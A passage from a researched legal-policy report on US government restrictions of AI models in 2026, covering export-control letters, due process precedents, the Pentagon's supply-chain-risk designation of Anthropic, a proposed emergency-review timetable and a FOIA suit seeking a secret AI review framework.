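A developer can also make a due process argument, because an exemption from the APA can't remove a constitutional right. Anthropic knew exactly what the letter prohibited, so it couldn't easily complain that the ban was vague. But Lutnick told it to apply for a licence, and outsiders know of no criteria for granting one. Hornsby was in a similar position in Atlanta, except that Anthropic's models were already on sale, so it stood to lose an existing business. *Gilmore* would be of limited use to the government here,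 because the Ninth Circuit relied partly on the absence of criminal penalties, and Lutnick had threatened Anthropic with them.

The government could reply that nobody has a right to export. The Supreme Court held in *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904) that no individual has a vested right to trade with foreign nations, and judges are usually reluctant to second-guess officials on national security. Anthropic would answer that the letter also cut off customers inside the United States.

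Officials must act within the powers Congress gave them, whether or not they publish their standards. Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued in June, argued among other things that officials had exceeded those powers, according to Mayer Brown. A judge could have decided that question by comparing the letter with the statute, without seeing any secret criteria.

Commerce could also have acted more openly. Mayer Brown points out that the department could list AI models in 0Y521, a holding category of its export regulations, once it had identified the technical features that worry it. Every developer could then have read the limits. A listing might have taken longer than the few hours that officials allowed themselves on 12 June, but they could have published one while the letter was in force.

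### The review framework

The export exemption covers only "functions exercised under" the export statute. Officials created the review framework under an executive order, so the ordinary APA rules apply unless the framework is exempt for another reason.

The duty to publish may not apply if no agency adopted the framework and it is legally the president's own document. The APA binds agencies, and the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president isn't one. But the executive order gave the work to three departments, all of which are agencies. The Office of the National Cyber Director also answered Protect Democracy's request by claiming exemptions under FOIA, which is section 552. That suggests the office accepts that the statute covers it.

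The framework's voluntary status gives officials a stronger defence. They can call the framework a policy statement to avoid public comment, and they can argue that it has no legal consequences for a court to review. The second argument depends on what happens to companies that decline to take part. Kessler's remark to Congress about the tools his bureau can use would help a company show that the consequences are real, but the company would have to be willing to sue the officials who will review its next model.

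The protection against unpublished rules would help small companies most. The three companies that commented on a draft probably have actual notice of much of the framework, but a small developer that officials left out of the August briefing doesn't. If officials restricted that developer's model under the framework, it could argue that an unpublished rule had harmed it. Under section 552, the protection doesn't depend on whether the rule was sensible.

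A firm that fails to become a trusted partner would have more trouble. It would have to show that officials had refused it, but they could say that the developer made the choice. It would also need evidence that an unpublished criterion existed, which is hard to get when the criterion is secret. *Roth* would be an obstacle to its due process claim, because nobody is entitled to early use of a private company's product. *Holmes* is the closest precedent, since it also involved far more applicants than places, but the housing authority in that case owned the apartments, whereas the government doesn't own the model.

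*Lumba* doesn't bind American courts, but under its test the framework would conflict with the executive order if it does cover more than the cyber capabilities the order names. Officials who restricted a model because it could help with biological weapons, for example, would be applying a secret policy broader than the published one. An American developer could cite *Ruiz* for the principle that agencies must follow their own procedures. It could also use the test from *Atlanta Bowling Center* and ask whether anyone who had read the order would have expected it to cover biology.

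## Notice, reasons and appeal when part of the evidence is secret

To contest a restriction, a developer needs to know both the criteria and what officials believe about its model. Officials may have good reason to keep some of their evidence secret, such as an intelligence report on who has been trying to get access. American courts have faced the same problem in cases involving foreign investors, air passengers and companies on security lists. They have mostly let the government withhold classified evidence but required it to disclose the rest. They disagree about when the government may act before explaining its reasons.

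### Foreign investment

In 2012 Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four small companies that planned to build wind farms in Oregon, near airspace where the Navy trained. Ralls completed the purchase before notifying the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the group of agencies that checks foreign purchases for security risks. President Barack Obama ordered Ralls to sell, citing "credible evidence" of a threat without describing it.

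Congress had barred courts from reviewing such a decision on its merits, but *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review* explains that the bar didn't cover a constitutional complaint about the procedure. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for Ralls on such a complaint. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2014), the court required officials, at a minimum, to tell the company what they were going to do, give it access to the evidence they relied on, and let it rebut that evidence.

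Ralls had already talked to CFIUS and presented its own evidence, but the court called this "plainly not enough" because Ralls couldn't tailor that evidence to concerns it had never heard. Anthropic was in a similar position on 12 June 2026, when it spent hours talking to officials who, by its account, gave it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak.

The ruling is narrow. According to an analysis on JD Supra, it lets a company respond to unclassified evidence but not challenge the final decision, and it depended on Ralls already owning the wind farms. Most foreign buyers notify CFIUS before completing a purchase, so they have less property at stake. By analogy, a developer whose model is already on sale has a stronger claim to notice than one whose model is waiting for release.

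Ralls won its appeal but did not get its wind farms back. The D.C. Circuit returned the case to the lower court so that Ralls could see the unclassified evidence and respond, according to Justia's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments* (2014). The government then produced unclassified documents, and the two sides settled in October 2015, three years after Obama's order, without a judge ever deciding whether the wind farms were a threat.

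### The no-fly list

For years, Americans who were refused boarding by an airline could complain to the Department of Homeland Security, which would reply without confirming or denying that they were on the no-fly list. Thirteen citizens and permanent residents challenged this procedure. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), Anna Brown, a federal judge in Oregon, held it unconstitutional because travellers had no meaningful way to correct a mistake. She left the government to design a replacement, but suggested that it could give travellers an unclassified summary of the reasons or disclose the reasons to a lawyer with a security clearance.

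That October the government told seven of the thirteen that they weren't on the list. Under the procedure it adopted in 2015, an American who complains can find out whether they are on the list and ask for more information. Officials then send a second letter with the criterion they applied and, where they think it safe, a summary of their reasons. The traveller can answer in writing, and the head of the Transportation Security Administration makes the final decision.

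The four men who stayed in the case objected that officials had left out some of the reasons, withheld the underlying evidence and denied them a hearing where they could question witnesses. In *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), the Ninth Circuit upheld the procedure as applied to them and accepted that the government could withhold some reasons altogether. But each man at least knew which criterion he had supposedly met, and no public rule guarantees a developer even that information.

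The lawsuit took nine years, and another no-fly case shows that secrecy can hide a simple clerical error for about as long. Police detained Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, at San Francisco airport in January 2005. Her trial almost nine years later revealed that an FBI agent had misunderstood a form and ticked the wrong boxes. The government had fought to keep the reasons secret, but even a one-line explanation might have exposed the error within weeks.

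Officials can also try to end a case by undoing the decision. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let a man continue his lawsuit after the government had taken him off the No Fly List, because the government hadn't shown that it wouldn't put him back for the same conduct. Legion LegalTech dropped its lawsuit over the June directive after Howard Lutnick lifted the controls. Because he reserved the right to reimpose them, Legion would have had a fair argument under *Fikre* for continuing.

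### Lists of Chinese military companies

In January 2021 the Pentagon named the smartphone maker Xiaomi a "Communist Chinese military company", which would have forced American investors to sell their shares in it. Xiaomi sued two weeks later, and Judge Rudolph Contreras blocked the designation 57 days after the Pentagon made it. The Pentagon had relied mainly on Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI and on a state award to its founder. Contreras found this evidence insufficient. He also doubted that the security interests were weighty, because the Pentagon had not used its listing power for almost twenty years. The Pentagon agreed to drop the designation that May.

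Xiaomi won under the APA, which mostly doesn't apply to export-control letters. An August 2026 ruling is more useful to an AI developer because it rests on the Constitution. It concerns a newer list of Chinese military companies. Companies on the list can't get certain government contracts, grants and loans.

In October 2024 the Pentagon removed Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, from its list of Chinese military companies and immediately relisted it on new grounds. The Pentagon let Hesai see the unclassified evidence only after the decision was final. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), Judge Garcia held for the D.C. Circuit that Hesai should have had this evidence, and a chance to reply at least in writing, before the Pentagon decided.

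The Pentagon had argued that a company with advance notice might hide its links to the Chinese government, for example by spinning off assets. Garcia accepted that officials may sometimes postpone notice, but only if they show in a "particularized" way how earlier notice would do harm. The Pentagon hadn't explained what a publicly traded company already on the list would do with the warning. He also refused to call the error harmless, since nobody could know what Hesai would have said. Even so, the court left Hesai on the list while the Pentagon repeated the process.

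This test would suit AI restrictions fairly well. A developer that learns of a jailbreak in its closed model can hardly hide the model, and usually has to fix the flaw itself. Officials would have a much better reason to act without warning if a developer were about to publish the weights of a dangerous model, because nobody could recall them afterwards.

Hesai had a right to notice because the listing both damaged its reputation and took away its legal right to compete for government contracts. The drone maker DJI had lost on the same point four days earlier. It had argued only that the listing shut it out of its chosen business, yet it said it was still the market leader. An AI company would also have to choose its argument carefully. A public ban on selling a model might meet the test that Hesai met, but an unannounced refusal to make a firm a trusted partner probably wouldn't.

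DJI did win its argument about the government's reasons. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) describes a report in which the Pentagon had redacted all but the heading of a section on how DJI contributes to China's defence industry. The trial judge had filled the gap with arguments from the government's lawyers. The D.C. Circuit held that a court can uphold such a decision only for the reasons the agency gave, and told the trial judge to reconsider the case. He may now read the classified explanation privately and decide whether DJI or its lawyers can see any of it.

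A company can sometimes get relief before its case is over. On 7 August, a trial court suspended WuXi AppTec's listing until its lawsuit ends, according to 肖 (2026) in *禾赛、大疆诉美涉军企业清单案迎来新进展*.

### Appeals inside the Commerce Department

Export law has its own appeal procedure, in part 756 of the export regulations. A company directly harmed by an action of the Bureau of Industry and Security has 45 days to appeal in writing to the Under Secretary who runs the bureau. He may hold an informal hearing, and he must decide within a "reasonable time" and give written reasons. The restriction stays in force during the appeal unless he agrees to suspend it.

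Part 756 doesn't mention is-informed letters, but the better reading is that a company can appeal against one. The part excludes appeals against the issue or amendment of a regulation, and the government might argue that a letter creating a new licence requirement falls under that exclusion. But the regulation that Commerce Secretary Lutnick cited in June lets the bureau impose a requirement either by individual notice or by amending the rules, and a letter to one company is plainly an individual notice. The June letter may be harder to appeal against because part 756 covers actions by the bureau, and Lutnick signed the letter himself.

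An appeal probably wouldn't have helped Anthropic much. It would have gone to Jeffrey Kessler, who defended the decision before Congress and would have had to overrule his boss to grant it.

A company that applies for a licence gets more information. If the bureau intends to refuse, it must first tell the applicant the legal basis and, as far as security allows, the specific considerations behind the refusal. It must also name any changes that might lead it to reconsider. The applicant then has 20 days to respond. This process comes close to what the court required in *Ralls*. But the restriction applies while the company waits, and the government has up to 90 days to resolve an application or refer it to the president.

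The bureau already runs a much faster appeal for another kind of emergency, with firm deadlines that recipients of is-informed letters don't get. When it believes a company is about to violate the export rules, it can suspend the company's export privileges for up to 180 days without a hearing. The company can appeal to an administrative law judge, who has ten working days to make a recommendation, and the Under Secretary then has five to decide.

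### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic is the closest test so far of the reasons officials must give when they act against an AI company, although it concerned what the government and its contractors may buy rather than public access to a model. Two courts reached opposite results on the same events.

Anthropic had refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to drop these limits. At 3:47 p.m. that day, before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that the company was a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage or manipulate the systems they provide. He relied on two laws, and challenges under each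 go to a different court, so on 9 March Anthropic sued in both California and Washington.

Rita Lin, a judge on the federal district court for Northern California, suspended the measures on 26 March, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026) reported. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising the government, and had denied it due process by giving it no notice of the facts behind the designation.

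The government's entire justification was a four-page memo written after two of the three measures by Emil Michael, the undersecretary who now helps to lead Trump's AI task force. He mainly feared that Anthropic might switch Claude off or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it can't do this, because it has no access to a model once the military has installed it and any replacement must first pass the military's own tests. The government didn't dispute this, and Lin found that the company could readily have cleared up the misunderstanding if officials had notified it beforehand.

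Secrecy can't explain why they didn't, because the government later filed its whole record on the public docket. At a July hearing, after emails between Michael and Anthropic's chief executive were added to that record, Lin said it had "gotten worse for the government", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026).

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, decided on 25 September 2026, two of three D.C. Circuit judges sided with the government. The law at issue normally requires notice before the agency acts, but an agency head can postpone it for "an urgent national security interest" and hear the company afterwards. The majority held that the Pentagon had promptly given Anthropic its reasons and then a fair opportunity to contest them. It also found ample support for the Pentagon's decision. Claude's built-in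 limits had blocked tasks for government users more than once, and the two sides had disputed whether their contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing military operation.

According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority wrote that judges owe the Pentagon "more deference" on national security assessments. CCIA is a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court. The majority also held that a company can be a supply-chain risk without any bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant the term to cover hostile actors who work by deception.

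The later chance to contest the decision did not change the outcome. Foretek (2026) reported in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* that the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on 3 June, three months after making it, and that Anthropic filed a second petition to challenge the reaffirmation. The company also complained that officials should have told it about the reaffirmation sooner, according to Miller (2026) in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*.

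The two courts applied different statutes, so both rulings can stand for now, but they are harder to reconcile on due process. Lin expected officials to prove that they had no time to give notice, and found no evidence of this. The D.C. Circuit panel upheld a designation that took effect immediately on grounds of urgency, although in April the same three judges had called the question of what counts as urgent "novel and difficult". Five weeks before the panel upheld the designation, other judges on the court had required a specific showing of harm in *Hesai*. The law on the Chinese list at issue in that case doesn't mention notice, whereas Congress expressly allowed officials to delay notice for supply-chain risks. That may explain the difference, though Lin held that following a statute doesn't by itself satisfy due process.

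Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he had skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to rehear the case because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

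Lin's approach would have required Lutnick to give Anthropic his facts before he restricted its models in June, unless he could show why a short delay was dangerous. The panel's approach would probably have let him act first, and a judge would have been slow to question his assessment. But the panel relied on the Pentagon's prompt explanation, whereas Lutnick's letter gave a legal ground without the facts behind it. Deference also makes early notice more important, because if judges won't second-guess officials' technical judgments, the company's best chance to correct a mistake is while officials are still deciding.

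### Summaries, cleared lawyers and private review

An unclassified summary is the easiest way to let someone answer secret evidence. For example, officials might write that a foreign customer had shared its access to a model with a military laboratory, without revealing how they found out. But the agency writing the summary chooses what to leave out, and DJI's redacted report shows how little can remain. In criminal cases, under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, a judge accepts a summary in place of secret evidence only if it leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to make a defence. An agency that restricts an AI model doesn't have to meet that test.

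A lawyer with a security clearance can read the secret evidence and look for errors, but can't discuss it with the client, who is often the only person able to spot them. Britain uses "special advocates", who represent a client in closed hearings and normally can't communicate with the client after reading the secret file. In *AF (No 3)* (2009), the House of Lords held that people under anti-terrorism control orders must still be told enough about the allegations to give their advocate effective instructions. A cleared lawyer therefore works best when the client also receives a good summary of the case against them.

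In AI cases, the lawyer would usually need help from an engineer who also has a clearance, since few lawyers could find a flaw in a benchmark alone. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. A small developer may have nobody with a clearance when the government restricts its model. A company engineer who has seen a secret threshold can't forget it when working on the next model, so officials would have some reason to insist on an outside expert.

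When officials won't show the evidence even to a cleared lawyer, a judge can read it alone. This protects secrets best, but it is the weakest test of the evidence because the judge may become confident in claims that nobody has challenged. Judges may also choose not to look, as the trial judge did in DJI's case. In *Al Haramain* (2012), the Ninth Circuit held that the Treasury should have tried to give an Oregon charity a better chance to answer, through a summary or a cleared lawyer, before keeping it on a terrorism list. But the court found the error harmless, and the charity stayed on the list.

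### A timetable for an emergency restriction

Any of these tools can come too late. Xiaomi waited 57 days for an injunction, and Anthropic waited 27 days for one after Trump and Hegseth announced their measures. The June controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, so a court working at either speed would have ruled after they ended.

Officials could still stop a model immediately under a procedure with short, fixed deadlines. In the earlier example, a company with 200 employees has a model that finds flaws in the software that controls pumps and valves. The company releases the model to its partners on Monday 1 March 2027. That Friday, officials learn of a jailbreak that makes the model write working attacks on water systems.

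| Deadline | Step | Existing practice it resembles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Friday 5 March, 5 p.m. | The restriction takes effect. The written order names the model, the legal power, the criterion and the reason for urgency, and expires after 14 days | Federal judges' emergency orders without notice, which last at most 14 days unless the judge extends them |
| Saturday 6 March, 5 p.m. | The company receives the unclassified evidence, including the prompts behind the jailbreak, and a summary of anything secret | *Ralls* and *Hesai*, but after the action |
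| Monday 8 March | The company replies in writing and may propose a narrower restriction | *Hesai* |
| Wednesday 10 March | A reviewer from outside the office that issued the order keeps, narrows or lifts it, with written reasons | The export bureau's fast appeal, with shorter deadlines |
| Friday 12 March | If the company appeals, a judge holds a hearing and can read secret evidence privately or admit a cleared lawyer and expert | The options that the D.C. Circuit left open for DJI |
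| Friday 19 March | The order expires unless the reviewer renews it once, for 14 days, with fresh reasons | Federal judges' emergency orders |
| Friday 2 April | A renewed order ends. Any longer restriction needs notice and a reply first | *Hesai* |

The review takes place on 10 March even if the company is too wary of annoying officials to ask for it. The reviewer should also be able to hear from the partners who lost access, which in this example might include a water company that was using the model to find flaws in its own systems.

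Five days is enough to answer some questions. The company can run the prompts itself, test a filter that blocks the technique and, as Anthropic did in June, check whether weaker models give the same answers. To repeat such tests, the reviewer would need engineers who already have security clearances, so the government would have to appoint them before any emergency. If the evidence is intelligence about a customer, five days may not be enough to check it. In that case, the reviewer could cut off that customer and restore access for the others.

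If a flaw takes months to fix, officials can keep the model restricted beyond 28 days by justifying the restriction under the ordinary procedure, which they can start while the emergency order is in force. A reviewer who works in the same department may approve whatever the department's head has signed, and the hearing before a judge is the main protection against that. The Commerce Department could probably adopt most of the other steps by regulation, but because of the APA exemption for export controls, Congress would have to pass a law to reliably guarantee a hearing within a week.

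A timetable that starts with a written order also doesn't protect a developer that gets a phone call instead, as OpenAI did in June. Officials could avoid every deadline by asking for a delay rather than ordering one. To prevent this, the rule could require them to put any request in writing within a day, and treat a request that lasts longer than a week as an order that the reviewer must examine.

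## The attempt to obtain the review framework under the Freedom of Information Act

Anyone can ask a federal agency for a record under FOIA without giving a reason, and the agency must release it unless one of nine exemptions applies. Protect Democracy has requested the review framework under this law. By December 2026 it had obtained an official list of the records the government was withholding, but not the framework.

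### From the request to the refusal

On 7 August, three days after the White House briefing for technology companies, Protect Democracy sent the same request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security. *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked for the framework's full text, its legal authority, and records identifying the companies that were taking part or that officials had considered. It also asked for the equivalent records on GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws. The group did not send the request to the NSA, whose director decides which models the framework covers.

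An agency normally has 20 working days to answer a request. A group that mainly spreads information can ask for faster treatment if there is an urgent need to inform the public about government activity. The cyber director's office replied on 17 August that its limited resources would delay its answer beyond 20 days. The Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security didn't respond to the request for faster treatment within the ten days the law allows, and the science office asked for the request to be sent again by another route.

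The excuse about resources had some basis. The Office of the National Cyber Director (2026) reported that it received only 13 requests and processed 110 in the third quarter of the fiscal year, but still had a backlog of 144. However, the search in this case eventually found only 60 pages.

Protect Democracy sued in Washington on 1 September and asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies before the judge decides the case. In its motion, Protect Democracy (2026) proposed that the agencies finish searching for the records by 15 September and hand them over, or justify withholding them, by 30 September.

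Judges rarely grant such orders in FOIA cases, so the group had to show that the records would lose their value if they were released late. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) cites a 2005 case in which a judge made the Justice Department release voting-rights data before part of the Voting Rights Act expired. The law that GOLD EAGLE relies on was also due to expire, on 30 September.

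The group also filed statements from people who had to make decisions without seeing the framework. Josh Becker, a California state senator working on AI standards, wrote that "the Legislature cannot harmonize with what it cannot see." Griff Bohm, who invests in companies that test AI systems, said investors can put a price on burdensome rules but not on unknowable ones. Arthur Rothrock, whose company Legion LegalTech lost access to Anthropic's models in June, called each choice of model "a bet placed blind". All three had an interest in the outcome, but their complaint is reasonable, because a company can't easily undo months of engineering when the rules come out.

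The two sides reached an agreement in September, according to The Information. In a joint report to the court on 15 September, as Bot Mutiny recounts, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories:

- the text of the framework;
- records given to AI companies that disclose the terms of taking part in GOLD EAGLE;
- the documents that identify trusted partners;
- records that identify the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE.

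The group dropped its request for the names of developers in the review process and of companies in GOLD EAGLE. Neither version of the request has a separate category for the criteria officials use to choose trusted partners, so those criteria will be released only if they appear in one of the other requested records.

On the same day, the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, subtitled "Very partly", that the government had already sent 132 pages. These pages evidently did not include the framework's text, because the government was still withholding it six weeks later.

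On 30 October the cyber director's office answered for all four agencies. It had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld them all in full. The answer came twelve weeks after the request, which is fairly quick by current standards. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* notes that the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to complete a simple request.

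That letter is the last reported step in the case. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by 6 November. In most FOIA cases, the government next defends its exemptions in sworn statements and both sides ask the judge to rule without a trial. The government must prove that the exemptions apply, and the judge may read the records privately.

### The Vaughn index

Someone who asks for a secret record has to argue about a document they have never seen. In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), the D.C. Circuit therefore required agencies to describe each withheld record and give the exemption for it. Such a list is called a Vaughn index. Bot Mutiny summarises the one in this case:

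- the framework, a seven-page Word document dated 31 July;
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May;
- 28 messages to AI companies, totalling 46 pages and dated from 25 June to 17 September, that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

The index lists no record described as the terms for taking part in GOLD EAGLE. Either officials never gave AI companies written terms or the search missed them.

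The 28 messages are new evidence about who chooses the trusted partners. In them, the government told companies over several months which partners had clearance, which is hard to reconcile with the White House's denial in July that it approves releases. The messages began more than a month before the deadline for the benchmark that defines a covered model. Officials may have treated models as covered before they had a threshold, or whoever wrote the index in October may have applied the term retroactively.

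One of the messages is a letter from the Commerce Department. It may be Howard Lutnick's letter of 26 June, which had a list of approved organisations attached.

The government relies on four exemptions.

| Exemption | What the government must show | Records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, national security | An authorised official properly classified the information and can describe the damage that disclosure would do | Framework, partner messages |
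| 3, other statutes | Another law requires secrecy and covers this information. The government cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Framework, partner messages |
| 4, business information | The information is commercial and confidential, and came from someone outside the government | Partner messages |
| 5, internal records | The record is internal to the government, and a legal privilege would protect it in a lawsuit | Framework, draft order |

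Since 2016, an agency must usually also show that it reasonably foresees harm to the interest the exemption protects. A general worry that officials will speak less freely isn't enough.

### The claim that the framework is classified

The cyber director's office wrote that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security." But in August a White House official had implied that the framework was unclassified, and Axios pointed out that the executive order doesn't designate it as classified.

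Officials had also shown a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which jointly submitted edits, according to press reports relayed by Data Privacy and Security Insider. Under the 2009 executive order on classification, officials may share classified information only with people who have a security clearance and need to know it. The order's closest phrase to "grave damage" is "exceptionally grave damage", its test for top secret material. If the whole document is top secret, everyone who read it at those companies should have had a top secret clearance.

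The August remark probably won't defeat the exemption by itself. The D.C. Circuit treats information as already public only if an official, documented disclosure revealed that same information, and an anonymous comment about a document's status doesn't reveal its contents. The official may also have been wrong, or only part of the framework may be classified.

The government could also have classified the framework after Protect Democracy asked for it. The 2009 order allows this, but only one document at a time and under the direction of the agency's head, its deputy head or a designated senior official. The government should therefore have to state who classified the framework and when.

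Protect Democracy's best argument is based on the document's classification markings. The 2009 order generally requires officials to mark the classification of each portion, usually each paragraph. The government can't use exemption 1 to withhold any paragraph of the framework that is marked unclassified.

The government still has the advantage on anything marked classified, because judges usually accept a sworn explanation of the danger of releasing it if the explanation is logical or plausible. Protect Democracy also assumed that the framework was unclassified and wrote in its complaint that it "does not seek classified information". The government could now argue that the group has given up any claim to the classified parts.

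Exemption 3 looks like a much weaker basis for withholding the framework. The 2015 act protects "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" that others share with the government. An indicator might be a description of a security flaw, and a defensive measure might be a technique for blocking an attack. The framework is a procedure that officials wrote themselves, so the act seems unlikely to cover all seven pages.

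### Working law and the framework

Exemption 5 protects officials' candid discussions before a decision, but an agency cannot use it to withhold its "working law", meaning the rules and reasons the agency actually applies.

The main case is *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975). Sears asked for memos in which lawyers at the National Labor Relations Board explained whether to bring charges of unfair labour practices. The Supreme Court held that memos that ended a case by rejecting charges were final decisions, so the board had to release them. The board could withhold memos that told staff to bring charges, because its lawyers wrote those to prepare for an upcoming lawsuit.

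The framework looks much more like a final decision than a proposal. Officials announced they had finished it, and the companies at the August briefing agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). The companies' edits cause another problem for the government, because exemption 5 covers only communications within or between agencies. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to apply it to letters from outsiders arguing for their own interests.

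The government has a better argument in the presidential communications privilege, which can protect final documents as well as drafts. But in 2013 a federal judge in Washington, Ellen Huvelle, ordered the release of an unclassified directive by President Obama on foreign aid and development. Officials had distributed it well beyond the president's close advisers as guidance to follow, and she objected to governing by "secret law". Her ruling doesn't bind other judges, but a framework that officials share with private companies is even less like confidential advice to a president.

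The working law argument can defeat only exemption 5. The government can still withhold any paragraph that the judge finds is properly classified, even if officials apply it every day.

### The draft order and the partner messages

The government's case for withholding is strongest for the draft executive order, which dates from nine days before Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The draft includes a discussion between the cyber director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel about legal authority. The privileges for deliberations and legal advice probably both apply. In a 2014 case brought by EFF, the D.C. Circuit held that an opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel doesn't become an agency's working law unless the agency adopts it.

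The government presents this draft as its record of the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. Protect Democracy could answer that officials have adopted the draft's legal analysis, but it would need evidence. It might do better to challenge the government's search for records. Officials finished the framework more than two months after the draft, and someone may have written down in the meantime which law allowed it. If nobody did, there is no such record to obtain under FOIA.

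The case over the 28 partner messages is closer. The government says the names come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted for national security purposes. A customer list is ordinary confidential business information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that such information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private too.

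But the government itself decides whether to clear a partner, so that decision isn't information from a company. In *Bloomberg v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2010), the Second Circuit ordered the Federal Reserve to disclose which banks had received emergency loans, holding that its decision to lend was not information obtained from the banks. Protect Democracy could make the same argument about officials' decisions on partners, although the ruling doesn't bind courts in Washington and the Federal Reserve was lending its own money.

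Exemption 1 might still protect some names, since a foreign intelligence service might want to know which power companies have a model that finds flaws in their systems. But that doesn't justify withholding every date, condition of access or count of approved partners. The 2015 act is again a weak basis for withholding, because a customer's name doesn't normally describe a cyber threat.

### Internal rules after *Milner*

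Until 2011, the government would have had an easier way to withhold a document like the framework. Exemption 2 covers records about an agency's "internal personnel rules and practices", and since 1981 the D.C. Circuit had also let agencies use it to withhold internal instructions that might help someone evade the law.

Glen Milner, who lived in the Puget Sound area of Washington state, asked the Navy for maps and data on the possible effects of explosions at a local weapons depot. The Navy refused, citing exemption 2. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that the exemption covers only personnel matters such as hiring, pay and discipline. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the government could classify dangerous information or ask Congress for a new exemption.

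The cyber director's office therefore can't withhold the framework just because a developer might use it to prepare for the review. After *Milner*, officials also have a reason to classify procedures they would once have withheld as internal, although there is no evidence that they did so here.

### The secret procedure for shutting down mobile networks

The closest precedent on a secret procedure is *EPIC v. Department of Homeland Security* (2015), and it favours the government. EPIC, a privacy group, asked for Standard Operating Procedure 303, a protocol for shutting down mobile networks in an emergency, for example to stop someone from setting off a bomb by phone. Its request included the criteria for a shutdown, a "series of questions" that officials use to decide whether one is necessary.

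The department first said it had no such record. It then found the protocol and released a version with nearly everything blacked out. A trial judge ordered it to release the text, but the D.C. Circuit reversed under exemption 7(F), which covers law enforcement records whose disclosure could endanger someone's life or physical safety. The court held that the department didn't have to identify the people at risk, only to show that a criminal who knew the protocol could interfere with a shutdown and that people might die as a result.

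A judge could follow the same reasoning if the government showed that part of the framework would help someone carry out a serious attack. But the government hasn't claimed exemption 7 in this case, and the danger of releasing the framework is less obvious. Someone who knows the questions in the shutdown protocol might be able to pose as an official. It is harder to see how an attacker could use a 30-day timetable or a rule on who may handle a developer's model. The threshold for covered models may be more sensitive, but Protect Democracy has said it isn't requesting the threshold.

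### The duty to release separable parts

Even if an exemption applies, an agency must release any "reasonably segregable portion" of the record. In *EPIC*, the D.C. Circuit sent the case back so that the trial judge could decide whether the department had to release more of the protocol.

The cyber director's office claims that it cannot separate out and release any part of the 60 pages. This is the hardest part of the office's position to believe in the case of the framework. The framework has to cover intellectual property, for example, and releasing a clause about who owns the results of a test is unlikely to cause grave damage to national security. Officials may withhold harmless words if only meaningless fragments would remain, but seven pages of procedure probably include whole paragraphs that make sense on their own.

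If Protect Democracy wins, the most likely result is therefore a redacted copy of the framework, perhaps with a few details from the partner messages.

### What a successful request would leave unpublished

If Protect Democracy won in full, the public would get the framework as it stood on 31 July 2026, but not the NSA's benchmark or the criteria for export-control letters. If officials have since changed the framework, Protect Democracy might need to make another request and wait again, while developers release new models every few weeks or months.

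FOIA also covers only existing records. In *Sears*, the Supreme Court noted that the act doesn't require an agency to write an opinion it wouldn't otherwise have to write. If officials chose trusted partners by phone without writing down their criteria, a FOIA request can't obtain them.

A court's power to order publication is also limited. In *CREW v. Department of Justice* (2017), the D.C. Circuit held that a judge can order an agency to give records to the party that sued, but not to publish them. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in a 2019 case. The limit matters little for the current framework, because Protect Democracy intends to post whatever it receives.

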